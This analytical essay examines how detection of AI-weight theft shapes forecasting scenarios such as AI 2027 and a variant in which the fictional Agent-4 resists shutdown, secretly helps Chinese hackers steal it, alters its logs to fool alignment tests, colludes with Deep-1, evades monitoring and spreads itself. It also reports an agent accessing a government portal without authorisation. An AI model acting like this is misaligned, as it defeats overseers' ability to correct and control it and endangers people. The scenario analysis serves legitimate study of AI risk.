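When a theft is detected, the other characters can respond to it. In AI 2027, the White House can retaliate and tighten OpenBrain's security because a monitoring agent raised an alarm. Without that alarm, the Americans would carry on as before, and readers would see the effects of the theft only in DeepCent's progress.

That may have influenced the plot, but this is an inference. Detection may simply have seemed more likely. In Veld's variant, the United States doesn't notice the theft of Agent-4, which shows that a scenario can work without detection.

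Facilitators have a similar incentive. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as mainly a teaching game, and players can't learn much about security from a theft they never hear about. Revealing it late makes the lesson more memorable. The facilitators acknowledge that people who both designed and ran the game were "pushing narratives in particular directions", though they don't mention doing this with thefts. A discussion at the end of the game reduces this incentive, because the facilitator can keep a theft secret during play and still teach with it.

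### How long real intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* covers targeted attacks that the Google-owned security company investigated in 2025. The median intruder had been in the victim's network for 14 days before anyone noticed, but for espionage the median was 122 days. SecurityWeek gives the overall median for 2015 as 146 days, so ordinary intrusions are now noticed much faster. But Mandiant has recently seen more cases that lasted between one and six months, apparently because of spies and North Korean IT workers.

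If OpenBrain took 122 days to discover a theft that happened in mid-February 2027, it would find out in mid-June, when AI was making its research ten times faster.

Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of Mandiant's cases, outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in 14%. Attackers who announce themselves usually want a ransom, which a state stealing a model would not. Excluding those cases, victims made the discovery themselves about 60% of the time. It is therefore fairly realistic that OpenBrain discovers the theft itself, although these figures cover all kinds of intrusion and the share for espionage could be lower.

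*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) explains that espionage groups often hide on routers and similar devices, which typically lack the monitoring that protects ordinary computers. One program they use, BRICKSTORM, stayed in place for 393 days on average. Many organisations keep their network records for only 90 days, so by the time they find the intruder they can't tell how it got in. Some intruders also delete the records. Mandiant warns that a victim without evidence may have to assume the worst about what it lost.

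An AI developer could know that a state had broken into its network but not whether the weights were stolen. It might then rely on a lead it had lost, or give up on one it still had. AI 2027 leaves out this uncertainty because OpenBrain detects the transfer of the weights.

Mandiant's figures are an imperfect measure here because they count from the intruder's arrival, and a spy may wait months before copying anything. In AI 2027, Chinese intelligence has been inside OpenBrain for years by February 2027, so by this measure the scenario is more pessimistic about detection than the typical espionage case. It is optimistic only about detecting the final transfer, and dwell times are almost no evidence about that. Mandiant also can't count intrusions that nobody has found, which makes the medians too low. On the other hand, few of its clients were guarding a single very large file with an AI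 monitoring outbound traffic.

### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

A developer can also fail to notice what its own systems are doing. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent was researching public medical spending, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its models accessed patient records.

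According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on OpenAI's statement and reporting by the Guardian, OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, about two months after the breach, while reviewing old training and evaluation records. It had started the review because of a separate July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a public inbox. Staff read the email the next day, and the agency informed Australia's signals intelligence service on 15 September, 89 days after the breach.

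OpenAI knew for more than a third of that delay. The company said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account, and that it should have shared its early findings sooner. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's leaders don't seem to hesitate like this. The agency that owned the portal apparently hadn't noticed anything, and the Australian prime minister said an investigation would look into why.

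The comparison with model theft is imperfect. OpenAI was responsible for the intrusion rather than its victim, so it had a reason to be slow that OpenBrain wouldn't have, though a company that had lost its best model might also be embarrassed. No weights left OpenAI. An agent that looks things up online sends ordinary web requests all day, and a few improper ones are much harder to spot than terabytes going to an unknown server. A public statistics page is also probably monitored less closely than a frontier model. But a state would try hard to hide its theft, while the agent was apparently just looking for answers.

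The case is better evidence about delay inside organisations than about alarms. OpenAI had the records it needed in June but found the breach only when another incident prompted it to look. A later review could still uncover a theft that a developer's monitoring missed at the time, provided the company kept its records and had a reason to go back to them.

The exercises differ most in who has to notice the theft and how long the thief has before anyone does.

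| Account | Who notices, and when | Does the victim know who did it? | What the thief can do before then |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, the story | OpenBrain's monitoring agent, the same morning; the company tells the White House | Yes, almost at once | Take one copy of Agent-2 |
| AI 2027, the boxed explanation | Live monitoring misses the transfer or is off | The thieves hide where the data is going | Finish the whole transfer in under two hours |
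| Dean | The US government, within a month | Yes, in the forecast | Possibly return by the same route |
| AI 2027, theft of secrets | OpenBrain misses it for years; the government catches the last spy in August 2027 | Only after finding the spy | Keep collecting research ideas |
| Intelligence Rising | The facilitator decides; often late in the game | Varies by session | Use the stolen research for one or more two-year turns |
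| Wasil and colleagues | Intelligence agencies see signs of a plan beforehand; nobody is shown discovering the theft | There may be a suspect before the theft | Build stronger models, possibly while the developer pauses |

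## Later scenarios, including one with an undetected theft

On 11 January 2026 the AI Futures Project published Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the variant of AI 2027 with two thefts from OpenBrain. The second theft goes unnoticed because the stolen model helps the thieves. Kokotajlo and Lifland were heavily involved in choosing the story's events. Veld considers these events the most likely given his starting assumptions, and Kokotajlo and Lifland broadly agree that they are at least plausible.

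### What the variant changes

Veld made two main changes. OpenBrain now has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which start 2027 only a month behind it. Agent-4 also resists being shut down. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, Agent-4 lets OpenBrain turn it off, which Kokotajlo now admits is a flaw.

Veld also assumed that alignment is slightly easier, that the US government is somewhat more competent, and that AIs' ability to persuade people matters more. He kept the dates the same. With so many changes, we can't attribute all the differences between the two stories to the hidden theft.

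Well before that theft, the closer competition leads the companies to release powerful models sooner to attract customers and investment. One of these models, NeuroMorph's Neuro-2, updates the software that dispenses medication in a hospital network and removes a safety check to make the software run faster. Four intensive-care patients die, and the company's researchers find that Neuro-2 knew about the risk. People protest in several states, and Congress requires AI companies to give the Department of Energy the weights of their best models for testing. This creates another copy of each model that could be stolen, though nobody in the story tries to steal one.

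The deaths also make NeuroMorph more cautious. It raises the share of its computing power it uses for safety from 4% to 9%, compared with 7% at Elaris and 3% at OpenBrain. Elaris uses NeuroMorph's research to build Elara-3, which is mostly aligned, so by October the United States has a decent alternative to Agent-4, unlike in AI 2027.

### Two thefts from the same company

The first theft closely follows AI 2027, except that China has spies in all three leading American companies. The operation is "not subtle". The White House tightens security much as it does in AI 2027, but at all three companies. They comply, but each still cares most about staying ahead of the other two.

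By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, whose goals conflict with the company's. Agent-4 expects that OpenBrain may find this out and considers how to escape. It could copy its own weights out of the data centre, but it would then have few chips to run on, no powerful allies and no excuse if OpenBrain caught it. If China stole the weights instead, Agent-4 could run on DeepCent's plentiful chips, DeepCent's model Deep-1 might cooperate, and OpenBrain would blame the hackers if it noticed anything. Chinese attempts to steal weights are common in this story, and Agent-4 does much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity work, so it decides to let the next attempt succeed.

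The hackers get a full copy in early October, using much the same approach as before. They don't know that Agent-4 helped them. Agent-4 hides the evidence, and OpenBrain doesn't detect the theft.

| | Agent-2 | Agent-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of theft | Early 2027 | Early October 2027 |
| Does OpenBrain notice? | Yes | No |
| Do the thieves know how they succeeded? | Yes, as far as the story tells | No, because Agent-4 helped them in secret |
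| American response | More security staff and stricter contracts | None |
| What DeepCent does with the copy | Trains it further and names it Deep-1 | Gives it to Deep-1 to study, then freezes it within weeks |

Veld doesn't explain how the copy gets out so quickly. In AI 2027, OpenBrain limits outgoing data after the first theft, which would make another theft take more than three months. In Veld's story, Agent-4 starts carrying out its plan around the end of September and is in China by early October. Either the companies never imposed such limits, or Agent-4 got around them.

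It could plausibly do that if the limits were settings in software it managed, but it would have much more trouble with an unplugged cable. The government's staff on the security team would also have to miss the transfer, or rely on Agent-4 to report it. The theft is therefore most believable at a company where one AI runs most of the security and nobody independently checks the outgoing traffic.

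### Agent-4 in China

By October Deep-1 is practically running DeepCent. It handles security, writes the training code and decides which experiments to run. The staff give it Agent-4's weights to learn from and warn it to be careful in case the Americans are tricking them, when in fact Agent-4 is.

Deep-1 is misaligned too. It gets around DeepCent's monitoring, starts a few copies of Agent-4 and talks to them. The two AIs agree to work together because neither can take power alone, though each would like to betray the other eventually. They spread hundreds of thousands of copies of themselves through DeepCent's research.

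The first theft probably makes this alliance easier. Deep-1 is a modified Agent-2, and OpenBrain also developed Agent-3 from Agent-2, so Agent-4 would know a good deal about the model it was allying with.

Within weeks, Deep-1 is almost as capable as Agent-4, and DeepCent renames it Deep-2. Veld gives no progress multipliers, but we can use those in AI 2027 to estimate how much of this gain could come from faster research. There, DeepCent's two-month lag at the start of October is worth about 75 months of unassisted progress, and Agent-4 makes OpenBrain's research 50 times faster. If DeepCent, with half as many chips, got half that speed-up, it would make about 17 months of progress in three weeks with Agent-4, less than a quarter of what it needs.

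Most of the gain would have to come from what Agent-4 already knows. In the story, Agent-4 gives Deep-1 "a wealth of algorithmic insights", so China gets many of OpenBrain's secrets along with the weights. Someone who stole an ordinary model would have to work out the methods from the file, but Agent-4 can explain them and has a reason to do so.

### A shutdown without the full facts

As in AI 2027's slowdown ending, a whistleblower leaks the memo about Agent-4, and OpenBrain blocks the model's shared memory, but one copy of the model is already in China. The President then orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other's alignment, with the Department of Energy in charge.

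Elara-3 grows more confident that Agent-4 is working against its developers. But Agent-4 has already altered its logs, including the parts that would reveal its role in the theft, and it draws attention to Elara-3's most suspicious behaviour. The human experts find the results ambiguous. They conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned and that more training probably wouldn't fix it.

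Officials realise that the United States might lose its lead over China if it shuts down Agent-4, but they don't know that DeepCent is already using Agent-4. The President orders the shutdown, and the government begins to seriously consider a joint pause with China.

Officials in the story make a decent decision to shut down Agent-4, but they badly misjudge the downside because they don't know about the theft. Knowing about it could have pushed the decision either way. If they had known only that China had a copy, they would have had a strong reason to keep Agent-4, since shutting it down would leave DeepCent with the better model. If they had also known that Agent-4 let the hackers in, they would have had the clear evidence of misalignment that the tests failed to provide.

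The Chinese government reads the published test results and has to decide what to do with its own copy of Agent-4. Deep-1 encourages the experts to doubt the results, and many come to think Agent-4 might be better aligned than Elara-3. On this view, the Americans shut Agent-4 down because it wouldn't help them dominate the world. DeepCent freezes Agent-4 anyway, partly because Deep-2 is now nearly as good, but keeps the weights. Before it is frozen, Agent-4 copies itself to several cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud providers around the world.

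In early November, American intelligence discovers that DeepCent has a model far better than Deep-1 was less than two months earlier. The United States has fallen behind for the first time. The President makes OpenBrain sell most of its computing power to Elaris, which has taken over NeuroMorph. Elaris puts more than 300,000 AI researchers to work on Elara-3 and spends 20% of its computing power on alignment and control.

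Knowing the cause of China's gain would help Washington predict what comes next, although it can respond to the size of the gain without knowing the cause. If DeepCent had made a breakthrough by itself, it might soon make another, whereas if it had stolen a model, its next jump would probably depend on another theft. Knowing about the theft would also have given the government a reason to check security at Elaris before moving most of the country's best chips there.

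### From leaked weights to a treaty

On 5 November, Agent-4 has its weights posted on public sites and underground forums, where anyone can download them. It then contacts the leaders of several dozen countries and offers to help them keep up with the United States.

The American government threatens to punish any country that runs Agent-4 and offers the others a share of 15% of its AI computing power if they let inspectors search their data centres for the model. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and start using Agent-4. It gains control of weapons in some of these countries and works with a few terrorist groups to make dangerous viruses.

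In December an Iranian drone attack hits an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI development continues. The United States has narrowly regained the lead. Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, so they offer Elara-3 a deal. Deep-2 would get half of space, Agent-4 would get a quarter, and Elara-3 would look after the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. Elara-3 tells the White House, which accepts the deal.

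The public sees only an arms control treaty. At first it requires countries to switch off about 90% of the world's AI computing power. Later, as in AI 2027, an AI called Consensus-1 enforces both the treaty and the secret deal. The Chinese government learns too late that Deep-2 has betrayed it, and eventually falls. Humanity permanently loses access to three-quarters of space.

Veld was surprised to end up so close to AI 2027's slowdown ending. He had tried two other endings, but both had problems. The main difference is that the AI loyal to the American side gets most of space in AI 2027 and a quarter of it in Veld's scenario.

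### How much depends on the theft staying hidden

The theft needs to stay secret for only about a month, because once Agent-4's weights are online in November, the Americans know that a copy has escaped, even if they don't know how. Until then, the secrecy hides the one piece of evidence that could settle the argument about Agent-4's alignment, and it gives Deep-1 time to learn from Agent-4 undisturbed. It also makes the downsides of the shutdown look smaller than they are.

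Most of the later events depend more on Agent-4's aims. The table below considers each event in two alternative versions of the story, one in which OpenBrain notices the theft soon afterwards and one in which China steals an equally capable but obedient model. The entries are judgements, since Veld wrote neither version.

| Event | OpenBrain notices the theft | The stolen model is obedient |
|---|---|---|
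| China gets the weights | Still happens | Less likely, without help from the model |
| DeepCent nearly catches up with OpenBrain | Probably still happens | Likely, but perhaps more slowly |
| The United States shuts down its own copy | Depends on whether it learns of Agent-4's role | No reason to do it |
| China takes the lead | Likely if the shutdown still happens | Less likely, since OpenBrain keeps using its model |
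| The stolen model and Deep-1 plot together | Probably still happens | Doesn't happen |
| The model spreads to other governments | Probably still happens | Happens only if people release it |
| Misaligned AIs get three-quarters of space | A similar deal is possible | Doesn't happen in this form |

In the first version, the Chinese government already suspected a trick, and an American warning with evidence that Agent-4 had enabled the theft might have persuaded it to delete the model. But Deep-1 would have been advising the government on whether to believe the Americans, as it did with the test results. By then, Deep-1 might also have learned most of what it needed.

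If no theft had been possible, Veld's Agent-4 would have copied itself out of OpenBrain as a last resort. It could then have published its weights in much the same way, but Deep-1 would have remained a far weaker model. Deep-2 gets half of space because it has China's chips and the government's trust, so without the theft the misaligned AIs would have had much less to bargain with. The theft therefore seems to greatly affect the terms of the final deal, while its secrecy mainly affects the American decisions in October.

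### Objections to the story

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog thought the scenario put too much emphasis on stealing and copying weights and too little on the fight over chips. The commenter argued that countries afraid of falling behind might destroy chip factories, even if this also hurt them. The objection is fair, since Agent-4's weights leave a data centre without permission three times in about five weeks, first for DeepCent, then for the mining farms and finally for the whole internet. The story includes an attack on a data centre but none on a chip factory, although each host country needs its chips to use Agent-4.

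Another commenter said the American shutdown was theatre and expected the government to classify Agent-4 and keep it as a cyberweapon. That would narrow the gap with DeepCent but leave a hostile AI inside the American government. DeepCent does something similar in the story when it freezes Agent-4 but keeps the weights in case the company changes its mind.

A third reader doubted the December deal because Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have to prove that they had dangerous weapons they had been trying to hide. The reader also didn't see why other countries would trust a treaty in which the United States gave up its advantage for no obvious reason. Veld partly agrees. He thinks the deal could easily have collapsed and led to a world war, and he chose the version in which it holds largely because it was easier to work out.

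Someone else argued that neither the public nor the government would care about four deaths in a hospital. If so, the government might not have been ready to act on the leaked memo, and OpenBrain might have kept using Agent-4.

The idea of an AI arranging its own theft drew some praise. One commenter linked it to Kokotajlo's earlier essay on Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso, conquerors who relied on local allies, and suggested that an AI would likewise side with some people against others. In remarks published with the scenario, Kokotajlo says he hadn't carefully considered what would happen if China gave a stolen Agent-4 to Deep-1 to study. He likes Veld's analysis of this but finds the upheaval and the treaty that follows a bit too fast and too optimistic. He still takes them seriously because similar things often happen in the tabletop exercises he helps run.

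### AI 2040 and what would be left to steal

The AI Futures Project published its next big scenario, *AI 2040*, on 9 July 2026. In it, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe what they think governments should do, not what they expect them to do. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and they delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, governments allow dozens of companies to catch up with the leaders and make all AI research public, so a spy would have no algorithmic secrets to steal. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) explains that, roughly speaking, anyone can see whatever an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and can run the same experiments.

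The weights could still be worth stealing. Even a government that is allowed to experiment on a model would need a private copy to run it outside the agreement. It could instead use the public research to train its own model, but a large training run needs many closely connected chips and would be hard to hide. Stealing a model would let it skip the training run.

The thief would still need chips that nobody else knew about. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes how the plan would make these hard to get. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would all have to register and accept inspections, and data centres would need strong protection against cyberattacks. Eventually, either the United States or China could halt the chips in any registered data centre. A thief running a stolen model in one would risk being shut down, so the plan's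 protection against theft relies heavily on finding hidden chips.

If the rules worked, everyone could see everyone else's research, so each country's perceived lead would be close to its true lead. A secret project using stolen weights would be one of the few ways to create a gap that others didn't know about. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, America makes only good choices in the scenario, but other countries behave as they naturally would and try to thwart it when they have a reason to. Semafor's *View*, a sympathetic column about the scenario, calls some of its measures against cheating "pretty far-out" and compares the sudden cooperation between world leaders to a fairy tale.

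In *Plan A*, a follow-up post on further research, Larsen (2026) says that nobody has publicly worked out a rival proposal as a scenario in nearly as much depth. He would like to see many competing scenarios, including some that try to predict events. A version of Veld's story in which OpenBrain catches the second theft would be useful, because it would separate the effects of secrecy from those of Agent-4's aims much better than a single story can.

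## AI 2027 worked through with an undetected theft

In this version, the monitoring agent misses the transfer in February 2027, and nobody at OpenBrain or in the US government learns that China has Agent-2. Everything else starts out as it does in AI 2027. No published scenario covers this version, so the events below are inferences from the figures in AI 2027 and its supplements.

### What changes after February

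In AI 2027, the government puts its own staff on OpenBrain's security team after the theft, and OpenBrain closes most of its outside connections. If the theft went undetected, these changes would probably still happen, but later. The President has already added security requirements to OpenBrain's contract, and Dean gives the growing value of the models as another reason for the government to step in. In August, the speed of AI progress alarms the White House, which orders OpenBrain to restrict its internet connections further and starts wiretapping the company's staff. The White House would have reason to do both even without knowing about the theft.

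If the serious work started in August instead of February and still took 12 months, OpenBrain would reach SL5 around August 2028. In the slowdown ending, the race is over by then.

If the theft goes undetected, the United States doesn't retaliate, which makes little difference at first because the retaliatory cyberattacks in AI 2027 fail. The two militaries also don't move forces around Taiwan in February, so the spring is calmer. That calm may not last, because Chinese hawks want action against Taiwan in August to cut off America's supply of chips, a motive that doesn't depend on American retaliation.

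If the theft goes undetected, American analysts lose, above all, their reason to think DeepCent is close. Without Agent-2, DeepCent would probably still have been about six months behind in August. Competent analysts who didn't know about the theft could therefore estimate a six-month gap when the true gap is two months.

DeepCent's research speeds up as it does in the original story, but a shortage of chips still holds it back. Kokotajlo and colleagues put its pace in August at half of OpenBrain's, mainly because of that shortage. In Dean's forecast, China starts to separate and monitor its researchers after the theft because it fears sabotage. In this version it would have even more reason to, because the theft has to stay secret. DeepCent would also have to be careful about releasing anything that looked like Agent-2.

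### Going back for Agent-3 and Agent-4

If OpenBrain doesn't notice the theft, the route stays open and China can use it again. Agent-3 appears in March, and its weights take up about 10 TB. At the same speed as before, China could copy them in 25 pieces, each taking less than 20 minutes. If the connections were closed, the transfer would take more than three months.

The gain from Agent-3 might be fairly small, though. Suppose China steals it at the end of March, and DeepCent's research then runs at the speed OpenBrain's did a month earlier. If the weights give DeepCent a better research assistant but none of OpenBrain's methods, it is about 2.1 months behind at the start of August. If they also reveal everything OpenBrain knows, it is about three weeks behind. With only Agent-2, it is 2.6 months or one month behind under the same two assumptions. So stealing Agent-3 as well saves DeepCent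 one to two weeks.

China would also risk exposing the February theft each time it stole again. The security specialists Dean polled gave a 46.9% chance that the US government would find out about a theft within a month. At that rate, the chance that two more thefts would both stay hidden for a month is only about 28%. China's odds could be better, since OpenBrain has already missed one theft and its monitoring may be worse than the specialists assumed. But if OpenBrain noticed a later theft, it would probably search its old records and might discover the February one.

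China might therefore sensibly skip Agent-3 and wait for Agent-4, which is worth much more. But Agent-4 appears in September, after the White House has ordered the new restrictions. Veld's variant avoids this problem by having Agent-4 help the thieves.

### The October decision with a false lead

In October the Oversight Committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. Its members now believe that DeepCent is six months behind. If they vote for a four-month slowdown, they expect OpenBrain to finish it two months ahead. But DeepCent is actually only two months behind, so if it keeps its pace, OpenBrain will finish the slowdown two months behind DeepCent.

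The calculation is

lead afterwards = L − r × S

where L is the lead at the start, S is the length of the slowdown and r is DeepCent's pace. A pace of 1 means that DeepCent covers the same ground as quickly as OpenBrain did, and a pace of 0.5 means that it takes twice as long. The formula assumes that OpenBrain makes no net progress during the slowdown, which is roughly what happens in AI 2027.

| Case | True lead | Believed lead | Slowdown | DeepCent's pace | Expected result | Actual result |
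|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 2 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 ahead | 2 behind |
| Slowdown of about the length in AI 2027 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 3 ahead | 1 behind |
| Short slowdown | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 ahead | Level |
| Cyberattacks slow DeepCent by a quarter | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0.75 | 3 ahead | 1 behind |
| Shortage of chips halves DeepCent's pace | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 ahead | Level |
| American estimate is better but still wrong | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | Level | 2 behind |
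| China has also stolen Agent-4 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 ahead | 4 behind |

All leads and slowdowns are in calendar months. The expected and actual results always differ by the error in the original estimate of the lead. A shorter slowdown can make that error harmless, though it doesn't improve the estimate. With a true lead of two months, OpenBrain can slow down for two months without falling behind if DeepCent works at full pace, or for four months if DeepCent works at half pace.

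Measured in research rather than calendar time, the committee overestimates how far DeepCent is behind by about 50%. OpenBrain's multipliers from April to September add up to 113 months of unassisted progress, while those for August and September add up to 75. The committee is much more wrong about speed. A company six months behind would have OpenBrain's April multiplier of 5, while a company two months behind would have its August multiplier of 25. American intelligence would therefore be more likely to discover the mistake by learning DeepCent's research speed than by comparing the two companies' latest models.

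### Discovery halfway through

Suppose OpenBrain discovers the theft in early December, two months into the slowdown. The committee, which thought it still had a four-month lead, learns that it has no lead left.

The committee could end the slowdown immediately, which would leave the companies level with each other, but the safety work would be only half done. OpenBrain would have something like Safer-1, which is still misaligned. Some members would want to switch Agent-4 back on because it speeds up research much more than Safer-1 does. That might be the worst possible response, since the researchers would by then have good evidence that Agent-4 had been deceiving them.

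A better response would be to get more chips. In August the White House draws up a plan to give OpenBrain the data centres of its American rivals if the US lead is in danger. In the original slowdown ending, the President carries it out in November because he sees the gap closing. If the theft goes undetected, he has no reason to act before December. A month's delay probably wouldn't be fatal, because OpenBrain would still end up with five times as much computing power as DeepCent.

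If the theft were discovered in February, at the end of the slowdown, OpenBrain would already be two months behind. DeepCent's AI would be designing its successor by then, and extra chips might come too late.

Officials might also overreact and start to underestimate their lead, which they had just overestimated by four months. After learning that China had taken one model without anyone noticing, they couldn't easily rule out that it had taken Agent-3 and Agent-4 too.

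### Suspicion without proof

Suppose that in October American analysts see an even chance that China has Agent-2. DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain if China has the model and six months behind if it doesn't, for an average of four. A four-month slowdown would not leave the companies level in either case. OpenBrain would finish two months behind if China has Agent-2 and two months ahead if it doesn't.

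A two-month slowdown is safe in both cases, so the question is whether to continue for another two. Call the probability of a theft q, the benefit of the extra safety work B and the cost of falling behind C. Continuing is worthwhile if

B > q × C

If falling behind is three times as bad as the extra work is good, the committee should continue only if it thinks the chance of a theft is below one in three. But it doesn't have to decide in October. It could slow down for two months while it looks for evidence.

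The search is difficult because Agent-4 has been running OpenBrain's network security. Investigators would have to rely on older models and on records that Agent-4 could have changed.

Suspicion would also let opponents of a slowdown argue that China might have the weights. Nobody could prove them wrong, even if no theft had occurred.

### Does it help not to know?

Not knowing about the theft makes it easier for the committee to vote for a slowdown, because nobody can argue that DeepCent is only two months behind. Continuing with Agent-4 leads to human extinction in the story, so a slowdown based on a mistaken view of DeepCent's progress could still be far better than none. In the original slowdown ending, the committee knows exactly how close DeepCent is and OpenBrain still loses its lead by December, so some of the disadvantage of slowing down would arise even without the mistake.

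The slowdown in AI 2027 works only because the Americans see the danger in time and get more chips. A committee that thinks it has two months to spare is unlikely to merge six companies to get those chips, and might even prolong the slowdown. Meanwhile DeepCent, which has less expertise in alignment, could take the lead with a misaligned model. OpenBrain's safe model might then arrive too late to protect anyone from it.

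A false lead could also give OpenBrain's leaders a reason to keep racing, as their real three-month lead does in the original race ending.

China would also negotiate differently, because it would know how small the American lead was and the Americans wouldn't. In the original scenario, the General Secretary offers large concessions in November. Here he might prefer to wait, especially if OpenBrain had already slowed down. He would also have a reason to refuse inspections that might find Agent-2. If the two countries did agree to freeze their AI at its current level, the Americans would think they had locked in a six-month lead when the real lead was two months.

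On these figures, ignorance probably helps if it ends by about December, while the companies are level and more chips can still make a difference. If it lasts much longer, it probably does more harm than good.

### Two models of information in a race

The idea that a race can be safer when the competitors know less about each other is older than AI 2027. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of it. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ (mu), and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins the race and builds the AI.

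The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works properly rather than causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others choose (a Nash equilibrium).

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two teams with an enmity of 1. A higher μ means ability matters more relative to cutting corners. Safety levels can't go above 1.

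| What each team knows | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster, μ = 1 | μ = 2 | μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | μ ÷ 2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | Its own capability ÷ 2 | 67% | 33% | 15% |
| Both capabilities | The gap between the teams | 67% | 42% | 30% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak. A weak team wins only if its rival is also weak, which becomes unlikely as μ grows. When the teams know both capabilities, the leader takes large risks whenever the other team is close, which happens more often than both teams being weak. But when enmity and μ are both low, it can be safer for the teams to know each other's capabilities.

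The model covers teams that lack information but not teams with false beliefs. Armstrong and colleagues mention uncertain information about capabilities as a possible refinement but do not include it in the model.

We can add a false belief to the model. Suppose the enmity is 1 and the true gap is 0.2. If both teams know this, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and wins, with an 80% chance of disaster. Now suppose the leader thinks the gap is 0.6 and chooses a safety level of 0.6, while the other team knows the truth. The other team can then win with a safety level just under 0.4. The chance of disaster falls to about 60%, but the leader loses.

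If the leader makes a smaller mistake and thinks the gap is 0.3, the second team has to lower its safety level to just under 0.1 to win, and the chance of disaster rises to about 90%. In this version of the model, a false lead makes the race safer only if the leader believes the gap is more than twice its true size. The committee in the October example believes it is three times the true size. The result is hard to apply directly to the story, because the model has no timeline, no second chance for the loser and no way for the leader to discover its mistake.

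Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of two states, the chance that state 1 wins is

e^(m·k1) ÷ (e^(m·k1) + e^(m·k2))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. The two states' scores are k1 and k2, and m is the race's decisiveness, or how much a small advantage matters. If state 1 leads by 0.1, its chance of winning is 52% when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 50.

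With this change, more information often makes the race safer. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut back on safety when they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is larger in races where luck matters a lot, so these races are safer when both states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. The result of Armstrong and colleagues still holds in very decisive races with high enmity. In one example, the switch comes at an m of about 6. A state that doesn't know its own capability is always at least as safe as one that does.

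Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when states are confident that research will move quickly. AI 2027 is probably that kind of race by October, since a small lead in time becomes a large gap in ability. This is a reason to keep the two sides ignorant of each other. But Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race is more dangerous if the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's. It does in AI 2027, because OpenBrain and DeepCent both build AIs that could take over.

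Their equations don't cover false beliefs either. Each state may be uncertain how capable its rival is, but it knows the true range of possible levels and how likely each one is. A committee in this model would therefore know that DeepCent might be close, whereas the committee in the altered story is confident that it isn't, at least until someone suspects a theft.

Some of their historical examples do involve false beliefs. In 1957 the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The US government also underestimated the Soviet satellite programme, and President Eisenhower gave the US programme a low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957.

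South Africa's nuclear programme is a closer parallel to the altered AI 2027. South Africa secretly assembled its first bomb in 1979 and had five more by 1990. Its rivals didn't know how far behind they were and didn't race to catch up. The case suggests that a hidden advance can keep a race from starting, but DeepCent and OpenBrain are already racing.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, which analyses a related model, is less reassuring about a rival that secretly catches up. In that model, when the competitors are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A hidden theft followed by a long slowdown would let DeepCent catch up.

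### What could reveal the theft

The example depends on the theft staying hidden from mid-February to October, about seven and a half months. If the chance of discovery were the same every month, the 46.9% estimate from Dean's poll would imply a 1% chance that the theft was still secret by then. Mandiant's median of 122 days for espionage cases would imply about 27%. A constant chance is unrealistic, because a theft that goes undiscovered for the first month is probably harder to find than most. Still, staying hidden until October seems possible but not likely.

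The most obvious sign of the theft would be a sudden improvement in DeepCent's models. This would be stronger evidence between March and June than later, because DeepCent couldn't have caught up through distillation before OpenBrain released Agent-3-mini in July. After that, distillation would be an innocent explanation, or at least a less serious one. DeepCent could also have made a breakthrough itself or learned about one from its spies. And it could hide the improvement by keeping its best model private.

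American informants might find out sooner. Dean estimates that about 200 people had broad access to the leading Chinese company's secrets in 2024, and he expects that number to grow about fivefold. If 1% of them worked for the United States at the peak, there would be around ten informants. In the scenario, China catches the last informant in May 2027, which leaves about three months in which one could report the theft. During those months, DeepCent's engineers are working hard to get Agent-2 running on a mixture of chips, and it would be hard to hide the model's origin from all of them.

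The theft could also be discovered through China's spies. OpenBrain's staff go through security clearances in the spring, and the wiretaps catch a spy in August. That spy passes on research ideas and may know nothing about the weights, but an investigation could lead to the insider whose access the thieves used.

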